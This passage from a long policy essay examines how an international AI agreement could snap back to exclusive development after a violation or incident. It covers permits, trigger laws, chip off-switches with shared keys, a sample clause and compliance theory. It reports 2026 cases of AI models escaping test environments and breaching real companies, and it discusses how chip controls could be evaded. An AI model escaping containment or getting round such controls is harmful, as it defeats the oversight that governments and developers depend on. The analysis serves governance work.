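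The most effective safeguard after an incident would be to make the consortium stop its own largest training runs too. If the danger comes from methods that everyone uses, the consortium's models probably share it. A member that wanted to close the field for profit would also have to stop its own project. After a violation, however, this would be a bad rule, because a cheat could hold back the consortium while continuing its own project in secret.

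### Incidents staged on purpose

Finke warns that somebody could also stage an incident, and the 2026 cases suggest that this would not be difficult. Irregular's tests went wrong because a fictional company had the same name as a real one and an internet connection was open. A hostile employee could arrange both on purpose and later call it a mistake. A terrorist group or a rival state might also want the field closed, and either could stage an incident without being party to the agreement.

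An investigation into who staged an incident could take years. The reviewers would do better to spend the thirty days trying to reproduce the model's behaviour in a sealed environment they had set up themselves. If the model broke out again, the danger would be real, even if a saboteur had been the first to reveal it. If it could break out only with a password that someone had left for it, the halt could lapse. The saboteur would still have gained a month's delay and could stage another incident.

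Reviewers may not be able to reproduce a real failure, because models don't behave the same way every time. Anthropic found its three incidents in only six of 141,006 test runs, so reviewers would learn little from a hundred runs without a failure. They would have to recreate the conditions of the original test closely, which they can do only if the developer hands over complete records.

### Punishing the people who report

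A clause that closes the field after a reported incident gives developers a strong reason not to report. Suppose a lasting closure would cost a company $1 billion, and outsiders have a 25 per cent chance of discovering an incident that it hides. Reporting would cost $1 billion, while hiding would cost $250 million on average. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $3 billion to make reporting cheaper. If an incident led only to a thirty-day halt costing $50 million, a penalty of just over $150 million would be enough.

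Google's conduct shows that companies may keep quiet even without such a clause. It learned of the Gemini incidents at the end of July and said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test*. Google held that no public disclosure was needed because the model had done no harm and had stopped by itself.

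Governments can also have reasons to stay silent. While Australia was still investigating the Medicare breach, the security chief of the agency responsible told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. His staff had rated the incident low-impact. Members of an AI agreement waiting for Australia to notify them would have been relying on an official whose own agency had just been hacked.

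A company that stays silent about an incident can also leave dangers hidden at other companies. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found three incidents of its own the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. If fear of a snapback had kept OpenAI from disclosing the breach, Anthropic might not have begun its review.

The members could reduce this problem by treating a prompt report as a defence. A developer that reported an incident within five days would face at most a provisional halt, with no violation complaint over the incident itself, while one that hid it would face a complaint for doing so. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff look for the cause of a failure rather than someone to punish. Engineers find this useful because people who expect punishment leave things out. But with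 a complete amnesty, a developer could neglect its containment for years and escape any penalty by promptly reporting each incident. The members could withdraw the protection from a developer that repeated the same failure.

They would also need sources other than the developer. The draft treaty protects employees, contractors and officials who report violations or other serious dangers, along with family members who help them or are at risk. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from speaking and requires governments to offer them asylum. Testing firms could also be required to report. Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July. If it had also been required to tell an international agency, the clock for the Gemini incidents could have started about seven weeks before Google spoke.

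## How could a return to exclusivity be made automatic?

Driving becomes illegal when a driving licence expires, but the car still starts. A prepaid electricity meter, by contrast, cuts off the power when the credit runs out, even if the household would rather keep the lights on.

A return to exclusivity could be automatic legally or physically. It would be legally automatic if developers outside the consortium lost their right to train large models and no vote was needed to revoke it. It would be physically automatic if their training runs stopped without anyone's cooperation. The Iran snapback clause was automatic only in law, since each government still had to enforce the restored sanctions, and Russia and China refused.

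Careful drafting could make the return of AI limits legally automatic, but making it physically automatic would mostly require hardware that nobody had built by 2026.

### What governments would still have to do

Suppose the clause takes effect at midnight, while a licensed company in Brazil is in the middle of a large training run. Because the agreement binds Brazil and not the company, Brazil needs a law that forbids the run, and somebody has to notify the company's cloud provider or visit its data centre. Customs officers have to know which chips to hold at the port. If the company sues, a judge may suspend the whole order.

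The members could settle much of this before they open the field, while they still agree with each other.

| Step | Who has to act | What members could prepare | What they would still need on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind companies to the old limit | Each legislature | A law that takes effect when someone triggers the clause | Courts that don't suspend it |
| Stop rented computing | Cloud providers | A standing order to check a register of permits every day | Providers that obey |
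| Stop runs on a company's own chips | The company, or police if it refuses | A register of chips, kept in monitored buildings | Somebody to go and look |
| Stop new chips | Export and customs officials | Export licences that become void during a closure | Officers to hold the shipments |
| Check that training has stopped | Inspectors | Staff, money and a right of entry | A government that lets them in |

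A government that had prepared all this could complete the return to exclusivity in a day or two if it were willing. An unwilling government could stall at any step, but only openly, for instance by repealing a law or turning inspectors away.

### Permits, laws and inspectors prepared in advance

The simplest legal device is a permit that lapses unless somebody renews it. The American oil licence for Venezuela worked this way, but the US Treasury could renew it without anyone else's consent. An AI agreement could bar the issuing agency from renewing any permit once a member had triggered the snapback clause.

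The length of the permits determines how quickly exclusivity returns after the clause is triggered. If permits last 90 days and expire at different times, developers will have an average of 45 days left at that point. With seven-day permits, they will have three or four. But a training run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100 chips takes about 116 days, so it would need 17 weekly permits in a row, and few banks would lend money for a data centre on those terms. Requiring the agency to renew every permit unless someone had triggered the clause could reassure the banks.

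In the United States, a weekly permit might not lapse. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays valid until the agency reaches a final decision. A developer could apply every week and keep training while its lawyers argued for renewal. Congress would have to exempt AI permits from this rule.

Legislatures can also pass the implementing law before anyone needs it. Britain's United Nations Act of 1946 let ministers bring Security Council sanctions into British law by order, without a new act of Parliament. That saves months, but a minister still has to sign the order. A law can remove the need for a signature by taking effect after a stated event.

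Thirteen American states had passed trigger laws to ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. When it did in June 2022, the bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota took effect at once. Other states had to wait thirty days or have an official certify the ruling, and judges temporarily blocked several bans, including those in Kentucky and Louisiana. The best trigger for an AI law would be an event that no official has to certify, such as the publication of a member's notice. Judges could still block the law, and a later legislature could repeal it.

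The inspectors need to be in place beforehand too. The UN panel on Iran stayed empty because its members could be appointed only by consensus. Similarly, the World Trade Organization's appeals body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments.

An AI agency would have to inspect licensed developers during the opening anyway, so it could keep the same inspectors after a return to exclusivity. They should stay in their posts until their successors take over, and members should pay part of the agency's budget in advance, perhaps two years' worth. A hostile member could then disable the agency only by persuading other members to dismiss its staff, which is much harder than refusing to appoint them. Members could still remove an incompetent inspector by majority vote.

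### How the MIRI draft handles violations

The treaty draft by MIRI's governance team has unusually detailed enforcement articles, but hardly any of them are automatic. Of its two versions, the one by Scher and colleagues puts a council led by the United States and China in charge, while *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts a council of fifteen governments in charge.

Under Article XI, which covers disputes, the complainant can ask the council for an inspection of a suspected site once the accused government has had its five days to explain itself. If the council approves, the accused country must give access within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". In the version by Scher and colleagues, an inspection needs the council's consensus, so the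 United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The fifteen-member version requires only a majority.

Article XII lets a state take protective action if it has credible evidence that someone is breaking the treaty to build superintelligence. The state may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. These are last resorts, and except in emergencies the state should try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other parties agree not to retaliate. The council reviews the action only afterwards, so it cannot vote to prevent it.

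As with the Iran clause, a single determined government can act without winning a vote. But if no government is willing to attack a data centre, the violator can carry on. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. An attack on a data centre could likewise lead a government to shut out the inspectors on whom an AI agreement depends.

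Article VII comes closer to a snapback because doubt counts against the owner. If the agency can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. By contrast, for training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the fifteen-member version requires a developer to report the run in advance but treats it as approved if the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within thirty days. A permit under a snapback clause should follow Article VII, so that an agency in disarray could not keep the field open by failing to reply.

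The draft also makes withdrawal difficult. A state must give twelve months' notice, compared with the four months Finke recommends, and before leaving it must hand over its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be difficult in practice and cite North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a warning. They mention stronger options but leave them out of the draft: switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, new chips that need several countries' approval to keep working, and key data centres located in third countries that could seize them.

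### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

A chip could be designed to work only if it had recently received permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in every AI chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever has the authority to approve the chip's use, who signs it with a secret key. Once the circuit has verified the signature, the chip gains an allowance of calculations and stops when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

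Petrie's chip needs permission to run, rather than running until it is ordered to stop, because a stop order may never reach it. It could be in an unknown place, shielded from signals and disconnected from the internet. The reverse veto follows the same reasoning, since in both cases the restriction applies if nobody acts.

The chips don't need a constant connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes licences that a chip can check offline and that can be renewed by physical delivery. A military data centre with no internet connection could receive its weekly licence on a storage device.

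A chip could slow down when its licence expires instead of turning off completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal that would cut the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the 116-day training run would take about 32 years. But a hospital running an existing model on the same kind of chip would also find it almost useless.

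Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a mechanism better suited to a snapback clause, in which chips enforce a set of rules that expires after, say, three months. If nobody supplied new rules, the chips could fall back on a stricter basic set that still allowed small computations and approved uses of existing models. In an AI opening, the basic set could include the limit from the exclusive phase, so exclusivity would return whenever the more permissive rules expired without being replaced.

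Aarne and Petrie think these fallback rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. The members would also have to keep updating the rules' compute limit during the opening.

Under a "ratchet", a chip's rules could only become looser. Developers would like this because nobody could take away what they had already received, but it would also rule out a snapback. Drafters who wanted a snapback would have to tell buyers from the start that the rules could tighten again.

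### Sharing the keys

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states could hold the keys that authorise it. If five member states hold one key each, the number of signatures a chip needs determines how many of them must refuse to sign to close the field.

| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Refusals needed to stop them | Effect |
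|---|---|---|
| One | Five | Every state must agree to close the field |
| Three | Three | A majority can close it |
| Four | Two | Any two states can close it |
| Five | One | Any state can close it alone |

The last row is closest to the Iran clause. Aarne and Petrie discuss both extremes. If chips needed only one signature from any of several major states, no state could disable a rival's chips unless all the others agreed. If every bloc could disable much of the others' computing power, a country falling behind could use that threat to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

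If two of five members are to confirm a lasting closure, as the calculations on false alarms suggest, the chips should need four signatures to keep running. This would also make accidental stops less likely. Suppose each state independently fails to deliver its signature one week in a hundred, because of a cyberattack or a forgotten public holiday. The chance of at least one accidental stop a year is 93 per cent if the chips need all five signatures every week, and 5 per cent if they need four.

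Shared keys would also allow a new kind of cheating. After everyone had agreed to tighten the rules, a state might secretly sign an extension of the old rules for its own chips, which could not detect that stricter rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a majority to sign any extension, making chips report which rules they are using, and keeping the keys in devices that number every signature. A state could still claim to have lost the chips that failed to report.

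### MacAskill's switches and split weights

MacAskill's plan, in the note published by Forethought, puts the controls in the consortium's own data centres. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches. The consortium would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

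Unlocking a model would take two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four could keep it locked by refusing. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes in the consortium but would count as only one founder in this decision, so it could neither unlock the weights nor block the others on its own. MacAskill fears that the United States might take over the data centres after the project had built AGI.

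These switches would not restore exclusivity, because they control only the consortium's machines. They would be useful after an incident, when the consortium should also stop its own largest training runs. If members wanted to use switches to close the field, they would have to make licensed developers install similar ones before admission.

Split weights could help with models that the consortium shares. The consortium could give a licensed developer a locked copy that several members had to unlock again every week. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the developer might copy them while they were unlocked. The computer would have to prevent this, and if it failed once, nobody could take the copy back.

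### What was ready in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated twenty ways of controlling AI hardware. The ratings suggest that only the tools that need people to cooperate are ready.

| Tool | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closing cloud accounts | Usable now | Customers can move abroad or use their own chips |
| Export controls on chips | Usable now | Smuggling, and chips already delivered |
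| Inspections of data centres | Usable now | Inspectors can't be everywhere all the time |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Needs engineering, but no basic research | A large, well-equipped cheat might fake the location |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Approval of training runs by several states | Speculative | No prototype, and no settled rule for a state that fails to respond |

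Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop controls built into chips, and another four years to spread them widely. If the work began in January 2027, chips with these controls would become common sometime between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie had earlier proposed a quicker version that would use the security hardware already in some chips, but a skilled attacker could defeat it more easily.

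Cloud computing is the nearest thing to a physical switch that members could use straight away. A provider's software could check the permit register every day and end any large training job that lacks a valid permit. According to Ansari, providers already collect most of the information they would need, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. This could help providers stop training without cutting off customers who were only running existing models. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

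### Who would accept a foreign hand on the switch?

Ansari thinks many states would refuse to let anyone else disable their chips remotely. The MIRI draft supports this view, since it would let one country destroy another's data centre but leaves out shared switches as more than it needs. A government may prefer a small risk of an air strike to a switch that a rival controls.

Sharing the keys partly answers the objection, because no single rival could reverse the opening alone. The United States might accept a rule that let its own signature keep its chips running, but then nobody could stop it. Countries that import all their advanced chips would lose less by agreeing, since their suppliers can already cut them off. The likely compromise would subject smaller states to physical switches while the great powers merely promised to obey, and the smaller states would have good reason to call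 this unfair.

A false alarm would also do much more harm if it stopped whole chips, including those that hospitals and banks rely on, instead of just large training runs. The automatic part of the clause should therefore apply only to training above the old limit, and it should always be reversible. The permanent switches that Scher and colleagues mention would be a poor choice because members could not undo a mistake.

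The switch would also attract attackers. Petrie notes that a thief with the keys could authorise any number of chips, while someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips for good. The members could keep backups in several countries, use different keys for different batches of chips, and require several parties to sign. Licences that lasted for days would give them time to repair a broken connection, but the longer the licences lasted, the more slowly the switch would take effect. If each one lasted a week, a chip renewed just before the alarm could run for almost seven more days.

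Most chips already installed would lack these controls, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* expects such chips to stay in use in data centres for a substantial time. Inspectors could monitor them in the meantime, and members could admit a developer to frontier work only if it used new chips with the controls. However, requiring the new chips from the first day could delay the opening by years, and developers might not wait. Members could begin with rented computing and old chips in monitored buildings, then require the new chips as they became available.

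Physical controls could even make cheating more rewarding. If one state found a way to unlock its own chips, the others would still be held to the limit and would need time to unlock theirs. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on checking what each side does would probably be more stable than agreements enforced by chips, provided the checks work. Under an agreement based on checks, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once.

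This is a good argument against relying on the chips alone, but it is weaker if a short period of forbidden training could do irreversible harm, because the other states' freedom to respond would then do little good. Aarne and Petrie consider that possibility but doubt that anyone could gain a decisive advantage within hours.

### A sample clause

Members could write a snapback clause for 2026 using permits, prepared laws and the tools that already work. The example below assumes a consortium with five member states and an agency that inspects developers and issues permits.

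1. Every January, the agency publishes a reference limit. This is the amount of training compute that now produces the capability that the limit of the exclusive phase produced when the opening began.
2. A developer outside the consortium needs a permit to train above the reference limit. Permits last seven days and cover only registered chips in monitored buildings or chips rented from an approved cloud provider. The agency must renew every permit each week, unless a halt is in force, in which case it must renew none.
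3. Any state that is a member on that day, or the head of the agency, can start a halt by sending the agency a notice of a violation or an incident, with evidence. The agency must publish the notice within an hour.
4. Within 24 hours of publication, developers outside the consortium must stop all training above the reference limit for thirty days, even if their permits have not expired. After an incident, the consortium must stop too. Everyone may save unfinished models and keep running existing ones.
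5. Before the opening, each member must pass a law that makes the halt binding on companies in its territory as soon as the agency publishes a notice. The law must also require cloud providers to end large training jobs and customs officers to hold AI chips bound for licensed developers.
6. Inspectors may enter any licensed data centre at 24 hours' notice and stay in their posts until successors arrive. The members must keep two years of the agency's budget on deposit.
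7. The halt ends after thirty days unless two members have confirmed the violation from independent evidence or reviewers have reproduced the incident. If so, the restrictions stay until the members vote to lift them. Nobody may start another halt on the same evidence.
8. No state may leave during a halt, or on less than twelve months' notice. A state that leaves must first hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips.

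The second and fourth elements deliberately overlap. The fourth stops training within a day but depends on the law prepared under the fifth. If a judge suspended that law, the permits would still expire within a week, and the developer would have to win a second case to keep training.

The first element is the most likely to cause arguments, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. But members would have those arguments every January, rather than during a crisis or just after a company had been accused of something.

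### Running the clause day by day

Suppose the five members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. An engineer at a licensed company in Canada tells Japanese officials that the company is using four times as much training compute as its permit allows. Japan sends a notice. The table compares what happens next with what would happen under the Iran timetable if every stage took as long as the rules allowed.

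| Day | Sample clause | Iran timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Japan sends its notice, and the agency publishes it | Japan complains to a joint committee |
| 1 | Cloud providers end large training jobs, and developers stop runs on their own chips | The committee discusses the complaint |
| 2 | Inspectors enter the Canadian company's data centre | The discussion continues |
| 7 | The last permits expire | The discussion continues |
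| 15 | Inspectors repeat some of the company's declared work to check its records | The complaint goes to the foreign ministers |
| 20 | Japan confirms the violation from a mismatch in the chip register | The ministers discuss it |
| 26 | The Netherlands confirms it from the engineer's documents, so the restrictions will stay | The ministers discuss it |
| 30 | Without the two confirmations, the halt would have ended | The committee gets five more days |
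| 35 | The restrictions remain in force | Japan notifies the Security Council |
| 65 | The restrictions remain in force | The restrictions return |

The sample clause applies the restrictions first and leaves the argument for afterward, whereas the Iran timetable requires 65 days of procedure before restrictions apply. This would be unfair to an innocent company, but only for thirty days.

AI can change considerably in 65 days. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, gave a similar figure of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(65/122), or about 1.45, in 65 days.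 If models could do ten-hour tasks on the day of the complaint, new models could do tasks of about fourteen and a half hours 65 days later. In one day, the length would grow by less than 1 per cent.

The comparison makes the sample clause look slightly better than it is. Developers could still improve their models through better data or small training runs during the halt, and the consortium would keep advancing after a violation. The countdown also starts only when somebody complains, and task length would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 in the 84 days before OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

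The timetable also assumes that Canada enforces its own law. If Canada told the company to carry on, cloud providers in the other four countries could still close the company's accounts, and customs officers there could hold its new chips. The chips already in its Canadian data centre would keep running unless the other members persuaded Canada to stop them, because the chips of 2026 don't need a licence to run. If they needed a weekly licence signed by four of the five members, Japan and the Netherlands could stop them within seven days of the last renewal by refusing to sign.

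## Would states comply with a return to exclusivity?

As long as chips run without a licence, a return to exclusivity depends on governments deciding that they would rather obey than carry on.

Arms control scholars have argued since the 1960s about why states comply with agreements. Some think states mostly keep their agreements without coercion. Others reply that states mostly sign agreements that are easy to keep, and that hard ones need punishment for violations. A return to exclusivity would be hard to comply with because it would require a government to stop a legal and profitable activity, possibly because of something that happened in another country.

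### After detection

Fred Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined why the risk of detection might not deter a government from cheating. A government may accept detection if it expects to gain more than it loses. Iklé developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001) compared that article with four decades of later experience. Iklé warned that a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

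Iklé distinguished between restorative and punitive military responses to a violation. Restorative measures put the injured states back where they would have been without the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. He thought restorative measures deterred poorly because a violator gains if it isn't caught and breaks even if it is.

A snapback clause alone is a weak deterrent because it only restores the old limit. A licensed company that cheats would lose a permit it would never have had without the opening, but it would keep the model it had trained, so it might gain from cheating even if inspectors caught it. The members would need to add a punishment for the offender, such as a long ban on buying chips.

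Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, were much less interested in punishment. They assumed that states tend to keep their agreements, but admitted that nobody can prove it. There is no clear way, for example, to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes reasoned that governments follow the rule they already have because they have too few officials to recalculate their interests every week. Anyone in a ministry who wants to break the rule openly also has to win over colleagues who are used to following it. When a state does fall short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or changes that take time.

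Part of this applies well to AI. If Canada had already passed a law making a halt binding, its officials would probably enforce it unless somebody persuaded them not to. But Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as American highways work although the average driver exceeds the limit by perhaps ten miles an hour. Highways still work because each speeding driver adds only a little danger, whereas a single forbidden training run could produce the model that the halt was meant to prevent.

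In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agreed that states usually comply but doubted the explanation. They imagined a school board member who finds that an orchestra makes few mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise tend to avoid signing treaties they expect to break.

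Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

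Many past agreements asked states to change little, and those that asked for more often came with stronger enforcement. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it already was. The second, in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Governments made deeper cuts to trade barriers, and they also strengthened enforcement of trade agreements. Under the old trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. Since 1995, a World Trade Organization ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

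Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements, such as the 1987 and 1991 treaties that cut Soviet and American missiles, had no provision for enforcement. But the Soviet political system was changing so fast by then that it's hard to say what Moscow would have done without the treaties.

A return to exclusivity would be very deep in this sense. Chayes and Chayes may well be right about the officials who process permits, but the argument for punishing violations seems stronger when ministers would have to tell a company to abandon a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

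### When obeying pays

Downs and colleagues hold that a punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it. It doesn't have to match the harm done to others, so fairness is irrelevant to whether it deters. If we allow for imperfect detection and for what a state loses by leaving the group, their test becomes a simple condition. A state obeys if

gain from carrying on < chance of detection × (penalty + lost benefits of membership)

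Suppose a country that imports its chips would gain 40 by secretly continuing to train large models, and inspectors would have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. If caught, it would face a penalty of 30 and lose benefits worth 50, such as access to the consortium's models. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 80, or 64, which is more than it would gain, so it complies. It would keep complying as long as the chance of detection stayed above 50 per cent.

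Now suppose the opening has let the country learn to make its own chips. A ban on chip imports hurts it less, so the penalty is worth only 10. The country also needs less from the consortium, so the benefits of membership are worth 20. The expected loss from defying the closure falls to 24, and the country defies it.

| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Benefits lost | Expected loss | Result |
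|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports its chips | 40 | 0.8 | 30 | 50 | 64 | Obeys |
| Imports its chips, but the closure has already suspended half its benefits | 40 | 0.8 | 30 | 25 | 44 | Obeys, barely |
| Imports its chips, but sees only an even chance that others will punish it | 40 | 0.8 | 30 | 50 | 32 | Defies |
| Makes its own chips | 40 | 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 24 | Defies |
| Makes its own chips, and inspectors miss nothing | 40 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Defies |

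The numbers are invented, but they show why better inspections might not make the clause work. The country with its own chips would defy the closure even if it were certain to be caught. Russia and China have similarly been open about rejecting the restored sanctions on Iran.

The second row shows a problem the members would create for themselves. Membership is valuable partly because it lets a country's companies train large models, and a return to exclusivity would take that away from everyone. The members would have less to withhold from a state that didn't comply. They could reduce the problem by continuing to give states that comply everything except permission for large training runs, including the consortium's existing models, a share of its profits, and chips for running ordinary software. The E3 had no similar benefits left to withhold in 2025, and Iran quickly lost interest in the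 Cairo agreement once the sanctions were back.

The gain from continuing to train also varies. It rises when others obey, because a state that trains alone for a year could take the lead. It may fall sharply after a frightening accident, because a government that believes its own next model might escape control could see continuing as a loss and stop without any threat. States would therefore probably obey more readily after a serious incident than after another party's violation, which would give them no new reason to fear their own models.

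### When enforcing pays

The third row of the table depends on whether the other members act. If the country thinks there is only an even chance that they will, its expected loss is halved and it defies them, even though the inspections and written penalties are the same.

Iklé expected the injured states to hesitate. According to Roberts, he said they would have to show their "determination to make a double sacrifice", by paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race. They might also not want to spoil their long-term plans for relations with the violator. He expected little help from world opinion because people soon forget.

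States enforcing an AI closure would face mostly commercial losses. Chip exporters would lose sales, cloud providers would lose customers, and the members' own licensed companies would have to stop training. Suppose a member would lose 15 from the closure and 200 from an AI disaster, and the closure cuts the chance of a disaster from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. That reduction is worth 20 to the member, so it supports the closure. If one large state will ignore the closure and the chance falls only to 16 per cent, the reduction is worth 8, and the member would rather keep its sales.

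Defiance by one important state could make the whole closure collapse. Other members would stop enforcing it because they expected it to fail, and smaller states would disobey because they expected no enforcement. Even without a defiant state, each member would prefer that others do the enforcing. The European Commission waived fines for Spain and Portugal when it had much less at stake.

Roberts adds that states seldom punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Borders would confine an escaped AI model less than they confine a North Korean reactor, so such indifference should be less of a problem with AI, but only if governments believe in the danger. Evidence of the danger would often come from American companies or agencies. According to Roberts,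 the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many of those allies distrusted American evidence afterwards. He suspects that some also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

The United States weighed similar costs in 2026. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models after accusing Chinese companies of copying American ones by distillation. American technology companies objected, and by September the administration had done nothing to restrict the Chinese models. Many American businesses use them. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese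 open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

### Closing the field when nobody has cheated

An incident trigger could halt the work of companies that had done nothing wrong, which may look like a good reason for them to disobey. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modelled a similar arrangement, a cartel whose firms agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if a firm cheats or if customers happen to buy less.

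The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all abandon their limits and compete for a fixed period, then return to the agreement. Each firm keeps to its limit in normal times because the added risk of starting a price war would cancel out the extra profit from overproducing. In the model, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger.

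Every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price, but they still have to fight the price war. If they excused each other whenever nobody seemed to be at fault, any firm could overproduce and blame weak demand. Green and Porter give an example, using figures close to those for an American railway cartel of the 1880s, in which a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

One argument for the thirty-day halt for everyone is that developers would have less reason to maintain their containment if members waived the halt each time a developer claimed bad luck. An occasional halt that doesn't single out any developer for punishment may be necessary to keep them all careful.

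But the cartel has an advantage that an AI consortium would lack. Its punishment is a price war, which nobody has to enforce because each firm does best by competing once the others do. In a return to exclusivity, the punishment is more restraint. Each developer outside the consortium would gain by breaking that restraint, especially if the others kept to it, so the closure would need its own enforcement.

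If a violation freed everyone else to train AI as they liked, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the punishment would enforce itself, but it would also increase the number of dangerous projects. A snapback clause avoids that increase by requiring states to return to exclusivity, which they have much less reason to do.

The cartel model also assumes a stable industry in which everyone can see the same price. AI changes from month to month, and the records of an incident usually belong to the developer that caused it.

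### Four kinds of actor

The UN precedents provide little evidence of how powerful states would respond to a closure. Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iran were all much weaker than the permanent members of the Security Council, any of which could have vetoed sanctions on itself. The truce between the United States and China is the only earlier example between equals, and both governments postponed their controls when the deadline came.

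A middle power that imports its chips would be the most likely to comply. Chayes and Chayes recall that American pressure in the 1970s ended South Korean and Taiwanese programmes to build reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both governments relied on the United States for their defence, so Washington could threaten to withhold much more than nuclear technology.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in a student essay contest, sets out three conditions for economic pressure to work, taken from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the state cutting it off does. It must be unable to buy the same goods elsewhere at a similar price. And the concession must not require the target to give up something it considers essential to its survival, because no economic pain will make a state do that.

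Brazil would meet these conditions today if the consortium included all the main chip suppliers. Brazil would probably protest and then stop its company's training run. If China offered Brazil good enough chips at a reasonable price, the second condition would fail and the consortium would lose most of its influence. So the members have a practical reason to want China inside the agreement, whatever they think of its government.

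Getting China or any other rival great power to comply would be much harder. Finke assumes that without shared switches on the chips, great powers would lose little materially by breaking an AI agreement, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep trading profitably, which Finke considers uncertain.

Past arms control between great powers is not very encouraging. The Washington Naval Treaty let countries convert battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but Downs and colleagues note that the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected.

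The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is a more hopeful case, though a slow one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border and faced northeast across Siberia. Chayes and Chayes describe how the two governments argued about it for years, while the United States kept to the treaty and made a solution a condition for progress on new agreements. The Soviet Union finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

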